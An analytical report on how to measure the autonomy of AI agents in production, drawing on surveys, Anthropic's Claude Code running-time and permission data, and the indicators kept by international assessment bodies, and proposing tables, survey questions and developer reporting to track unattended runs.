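*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams. It found that 68% of agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five.

Those percentages come from a much smaller group than the 306. Only 86 respondents had an agent in production or in a pilot, and 60 of them answered the question about steps. With a random sample of that size, the margin of error on the 68% would be about 12 percentage points. This sample wasn't random, because the team recruited through its own events, an online course and social networks. The survey ran from July to October 2025. Pan and colleagues warn against treating their results as fixed estimates of how common a practice is.

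The interviews help explain the low numbers. Sixteen of the 20 teams set the agent's sequence of tasks in advance, and only one let its agent explore freely, in a closed test environment. Teams chose short runs because they wanted reliable results, so better models alone might not make the runs longer.

Later studies found a similar pattern in companies but longer chains of actions in coding. In *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), 12 companies rated their most advanced use of AI in production on a scale that goes up to level 5. Seven were at level 1, four at level 2 and one at level 3. At level 2, agents did limited jobs such as reviewing code, and people or automated tests checked the results.

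Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. A user's instruction set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Most of the agents in the survey by Pan and colleagues took ten at most, but that sample included agents in banking, healthcare and many other fields, so the difference doesn't show that agents in general became more independent.

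Counting interventions can also exaggerate how much of the work people do. *Atria Dawn* (2026) examined 588 tasks in which an agent had run into difficulty. People helped in 76% of them, mostly by adding information or changing the method, but took over the work in only 0.7%. A count of interventions would include both a customer who tells a shopping agent the right model number for a filter and one who gives up on the agent and buys the filter themselves.

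### One set of running times, two headlines

The most direct evidence on unattended work is in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The company recorded how long Claude Code worked on each turn, from when it started until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. Between autumn 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed.

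An assessment could therefore accurately report that the longest turns nearly doubled, or that typical turns stayed the same. The first is more relevant to where autonomy may be heading, because the most ambitious users are in that top thousandth, while the second better describes ordinary use. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter, and Anthropic suggests this was partly because the number of users doubled in about a month.

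When a product is growing fast, new users can hide a change in how existing users work with it. Suppose 100 experienced users let an agent run for ten minutes at a time, then raise this to 20. If 200 newcomers join and let it run for two minutes at a time, the average falls from ten minutes to eight, even though the experienced users have doubled their run time. Following the same users over time, or reporting newcomers separately, would avoid this problem.

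In Anthropic's figures, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have replaced approving actions in advance with watching and stepping in, so supervision does not necessarily fall as much as approvals do.

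Running time has other problems as a measure of autonomy. A faster model finishes the same work sooner, which shortens its turns even if people trust it more. The 99.9th percentile figure also covers only interactive sessions. In its later study, Anthropic again left out non-interactive use, which it says is a substantial share of activity. If a programmer moves an overnight job from an open session to an automatic schedule, the recorded running times get shorter while the agent becomes more independent.

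The company also has not repeated the measure so far. Its February study covered running times, while its June study covered actions per instruction and how decisions were divided between people and Claude. Both are informative, but tracking change requires taking the same measure at least twice.

### What if running times doubled in six months?

Suppose the typical time that coding, browser and business agents from several companies run unattended doubles between 1 January and 30 June 2027. The companies could see the increase in their own logs within days. Anthropic published its June study 47 days after the last month it covered. If the companies took as long, they would publish their figures for the full six months on 16 August. The table shows the earliest that each body could report those figures.

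| Body | Publication | Source | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report | A Key Update, if the team returns to its 2025 schedule | Developers' studies | October 2027 |
| OECD | A paper on agents | Surveys of programmers, or interviews | Early 2028, if it takes as long as the last one |
| OECD | AIM | News reports | Days after the news, but only if longer runs led to incidents |
| UN panel | A thematic brief | Developers' studies | 11 September 2027, if it is as quick as the first brief |

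The UN panel could be the fastest to reveal the shift, but it would have to choose this subject, and a gradual change would produce no single dramatic event to draw its attention. The OECD's paper would depend on which questions surveys include. Stack Overflow's question about letting agents run on autopilot might show the direction of the change, but not that running times had doubled.

The next full Safety Report would probably come too early to reveal a shift. If it appears just before the Geneva summit in June 2027 and stops taking evidence two months earlier, as the last edition did, it could only use studies published by early April. With a 47-day delay before publication, their data would end in mid-February. By then, running times would have grown by about 19% (a factor of 2^(1.5/6)). Readers could easily attribute a change that small to new users or a faster model.

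All these dates assume that several developers publish comparable figures, which is the weakest assumption. Anthropic has published such figures once, for one product, and no other large developer appears to publish a similar series. Without comparable figures from several developers, none of the three bodies could show a doubling across products.

Even when a company publishes relevant data, an assessment may come out too early to use it or may not highlight it. Anthropic released its study showing the rise in Claude Code's longest turns on 18 February 2026, 15 days after the Safety Report and five days after the OECD's paper on agentic AI, so neither could have used it. The UN panel had more than four months between the study's release and its own *Preliminary Report*, but the figures on agents that it highlighted in July don't include running times.

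### A real change of default

In August 2026, Anthropic made a change to Claude Code that could be detected without company logs. Until then, Claude Code by default asked users to approve its actions. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that from 14 August, new sessions on most individual and team plans would start in auto mode, in which software checks each action, allows it if it seems safe and blocks it if it seems risky. In October, Anthropic said it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

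The company argues that this is safer because people had stopped reading the requests. Users approved 97% of them. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people stopped a clearly dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. These are the company's own figures in support of its product decision, but they are plausible, since anyone who sees dozens of harmless requests will get used to clicking "approve".

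So autonomy increased, in the sense that people are asked to approve fewer actions, while the risk of each action may have fallen. A good assessment would record autonomy and risk separately. It would also need data on what users did before the change, because a quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission checks switched off, and for those users switching to auto mode adds a control.

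Neither AIM nor a survey of firms would record a new default like this one, which was announced on 7 August. If the Safety Report first covers it in June 2027, the information will be ten months old, even though finding it required only reading the announcement.

### The six indicators, body by body

The table sorts what the three bodies have published on each indicator. "Nothing" means that the passages on agents contain no such figure.

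| Indicator | Safety Report | OECD | UN panel | Best available measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products released | Single figure: 67 agents at the end of 2024 | Single figure: growth in software projects, a loose substitute | Nothing | The AI Agent Index, yearly but with changed criteria |
| Share using agents | Nothing | Single figure: about half of developers use them or plan to | Nothing | Stack Overflow's two surveys |
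| Length of unattended runs | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Anthropic, for one product |
| Default permissions | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | The autonomy levels in the 2025 AI Agent Index |
| Tools that act | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Stein, monthly for 16 months |
| Incidents | Nothing | Repeated measure, but for all AI | One incident in detail | AIM and other registers |

None of the bodies has an entry for any of the three indicators of how freely agents act.

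Some of these gaps exist because nobody has used existing measurements, and they would take very little work to fill. The data on action tools have been available since March 2026, and an assessment could include them with a sentence on their limits. Stack Overflow's second survey is another example.

Other gaps exist because no measurements are available. There is no data series on how long agents run across developers, no regular record of default permissions across products, and no count of the tasks that agents carry out. To fill these gaps, someone has to pay for new data or persuade companies to release it, because the existing literature doesn't contain it.

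### A short table in every edition

The simplest remedy is for each body to publish a table of the same few indicators about agents in every edition, with the date and source of each figure. Where no figure exists, the table should have an empty cell, because a gap that appears three years in a row is harder to overlook than a general remark about limited evidence.

The Safety Report is well placed to do this. Stein works at the UK's AI Security Institute, which also provides staff for the report's secretariat. Much of the sorting of tools is automatic, and the institute already uses the method in work with the Bank of England. For example, Stein found that the number of public servers with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, which is useful to anyone tracking shopping agents.

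Safety institutes could track default permissions by testing products as customers receive them. Testing ten leading agents every three months on four actions, such as running code or making a payment, would take 160 checks a year, which one or two people could do alongside other work. For each action, the testers would have to record whether a person, software or nobody approves it. A yes-or-no record would have worked for Claude Code until August 2026, but not after auto mode became the default.

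This example illustrates the main objection to a fixed set of indicators, which is that products change. Stein warns that counting public tools will stop being useful if agents write their own tools as needed. The share of action tools is also limited as an indicator because it is already 65% and can rise by at most 35 percentage points.

A body can replace an indicator without losing the trend if it publishes both versions for one year. Suppose that in 2027 the old definition gives 40% and the new one gives 50% for the same products, and that in 2028 the new definition gives 60%. Comparing 40% with 60% would suggest that the figure grew by half, but the 50% published for 2027 shows that it grew by a fifth.

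The definition of an agent needs similar care. In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) compared 11 official and other frameworks and criticised several for treating autonomy as a sliding scale. They argue that the important distinction is the structural one between a model that gives one answer and a system that repeatedly acts through tools and responds to the results. Under their test, products would still count as agents when their approval settings change, but a tracker also needs the autonomy scale to record those changes.

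Companies could also try to influence a published indicator, for example by shipping a cautious default and then urging every new user to switch it off. Assessors would catch most of this by testing the product as a new customer, including the setup screens.

### Questions about agents in official surveys

Official surveys could reach people who don't work in software. They also don't depend on developers' logs, and they cover agents that firms build from open-weight models.

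Finding a question that people can answer accurately is difficult. In *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a study of teams at a software organisation, 32 of 33 respondents said that their agent could carry out at least one kind of action, such as running commands. Their answers couldn't show whether they used this ability or how closely they supervised the agent. A national survey with the same wording might find that nearly every firm with a coding assistant has an agent.

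The threshold for what counts as use matters just as much. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) collects published figures on agents in production, which range from 57.3% in a survey by LangChain, which makes software for building agents, to 2% in a survey by the consultancy Capgemini that counted only use at scale. The surveys also reached different groups, which probably explains some of the difference. But a government that chose its question carelessly could still get almost any figure in that range.

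Surveys would do better to ask about a recent event than about a type of product. A survey could ask whether, in the past week, an AI system had made a payment, sent a message or changed a file for the respondent without anyone approving that action. People don't need to know what an agent is to answer this, and the wording can stay the same when companies rename their products. Some respondents wouldn't know what software does in the background, so the survey would probably undercount these cases, but the trend could still be useful if the error stayed similar over time.

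Adding a question to an existing survey costs little compared with running a new one, although statistical offices have limited space and need it for other topics too. Small changes would be hard to detect. In a random sample of 2,000 firms, a share that started at 10% would have to rise by about two percentage points before the increase was clearly more than chance.

Surveys are also too slow and imprecise to measure how long agents run, since few people could say whether their agent typically worked for 40 seconds or 80. They are best for measuring the share of people and firms that use agents. Company data are weakest on this indicator because one person may use products from several developers.

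### Regular data from developers

Only developers, and customers with access to the logs, can measure running times well. Each developer could report a few figures every three months in a common format: the share of runs in fixed duration bands, the share in which a person approved the actions, and the share in which software approved them or nobody did. Developers should report scheduled jobs separately, so that moving work out of interactive sessions doesn't look like a fall in autonomy. The Hiroshima framework would suit this kind of reporting, although it is voluntary.

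Part of the technical basis for checking a developer's figures against customers' records exists. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by jellyfishresearch, measured the length of Claude Code's turns outside Anthropic, using activity records in the format of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for software logs. However, the publisher is a vendor and its data are private.

Autonomy would be easier to track in some products than in others. A company can follow a whole session in its own coding agent, but Anthropic says it has no reliable way to connect the separate requests that customers' agents send to its models. The first reports would therefore mostly cover developers' own products and miss many of the agents that other firms build, including some that run in the background with nobody watching.

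Companies will also object that the figures reveal business secrets. Percentages are less sensitive than totals, because a company can report that 5% of its runs last over an hour without revealing how many customers it has. But a fair average across companies requires the totals, since companies with more runs should get more weight. The OECD or a statistical office could keep the totals confidential and publish only the combined figures, provided enough companies took part. If two developers report 10 million runs between them, the one that had 6 million can work out that its rival had 4 million.

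Gaming is a bigger problem here than with the other remedies, because the companies produce the numbers themselves. To look cautious, a developer could make its agent stop every few minutes to ask a trivial question. To impress investors, it could lengthen its agent's runs by letting it work slowly. A developer could also report either the median or the longest runs, whichever suited it better, so the reporting format has to fix the percentiles in advance.

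Some corrections for gaming make a measure worse at detecting change. *Intelligence Impact Quotient (IIQ)* (2026) proposes a score for how organisations use AI that rewards steps and hours of independent work. It gives less credit for launching the same job repeatedly, and it multiplies the score by 1 + *γ* ln(1 + *U*), where *U* is the amount of independent work and *γ* is a weight. The logarithm stops one very long run from dominating the score. But if *γ* is 0.1 and *U* doubles from 100 to 200, the multiplier rises by less than 5%, so a reader could miss a shift towards more autonomous products. Publishing the unadjusted figures and checking a sample against customers' logs would protect better against gaming.
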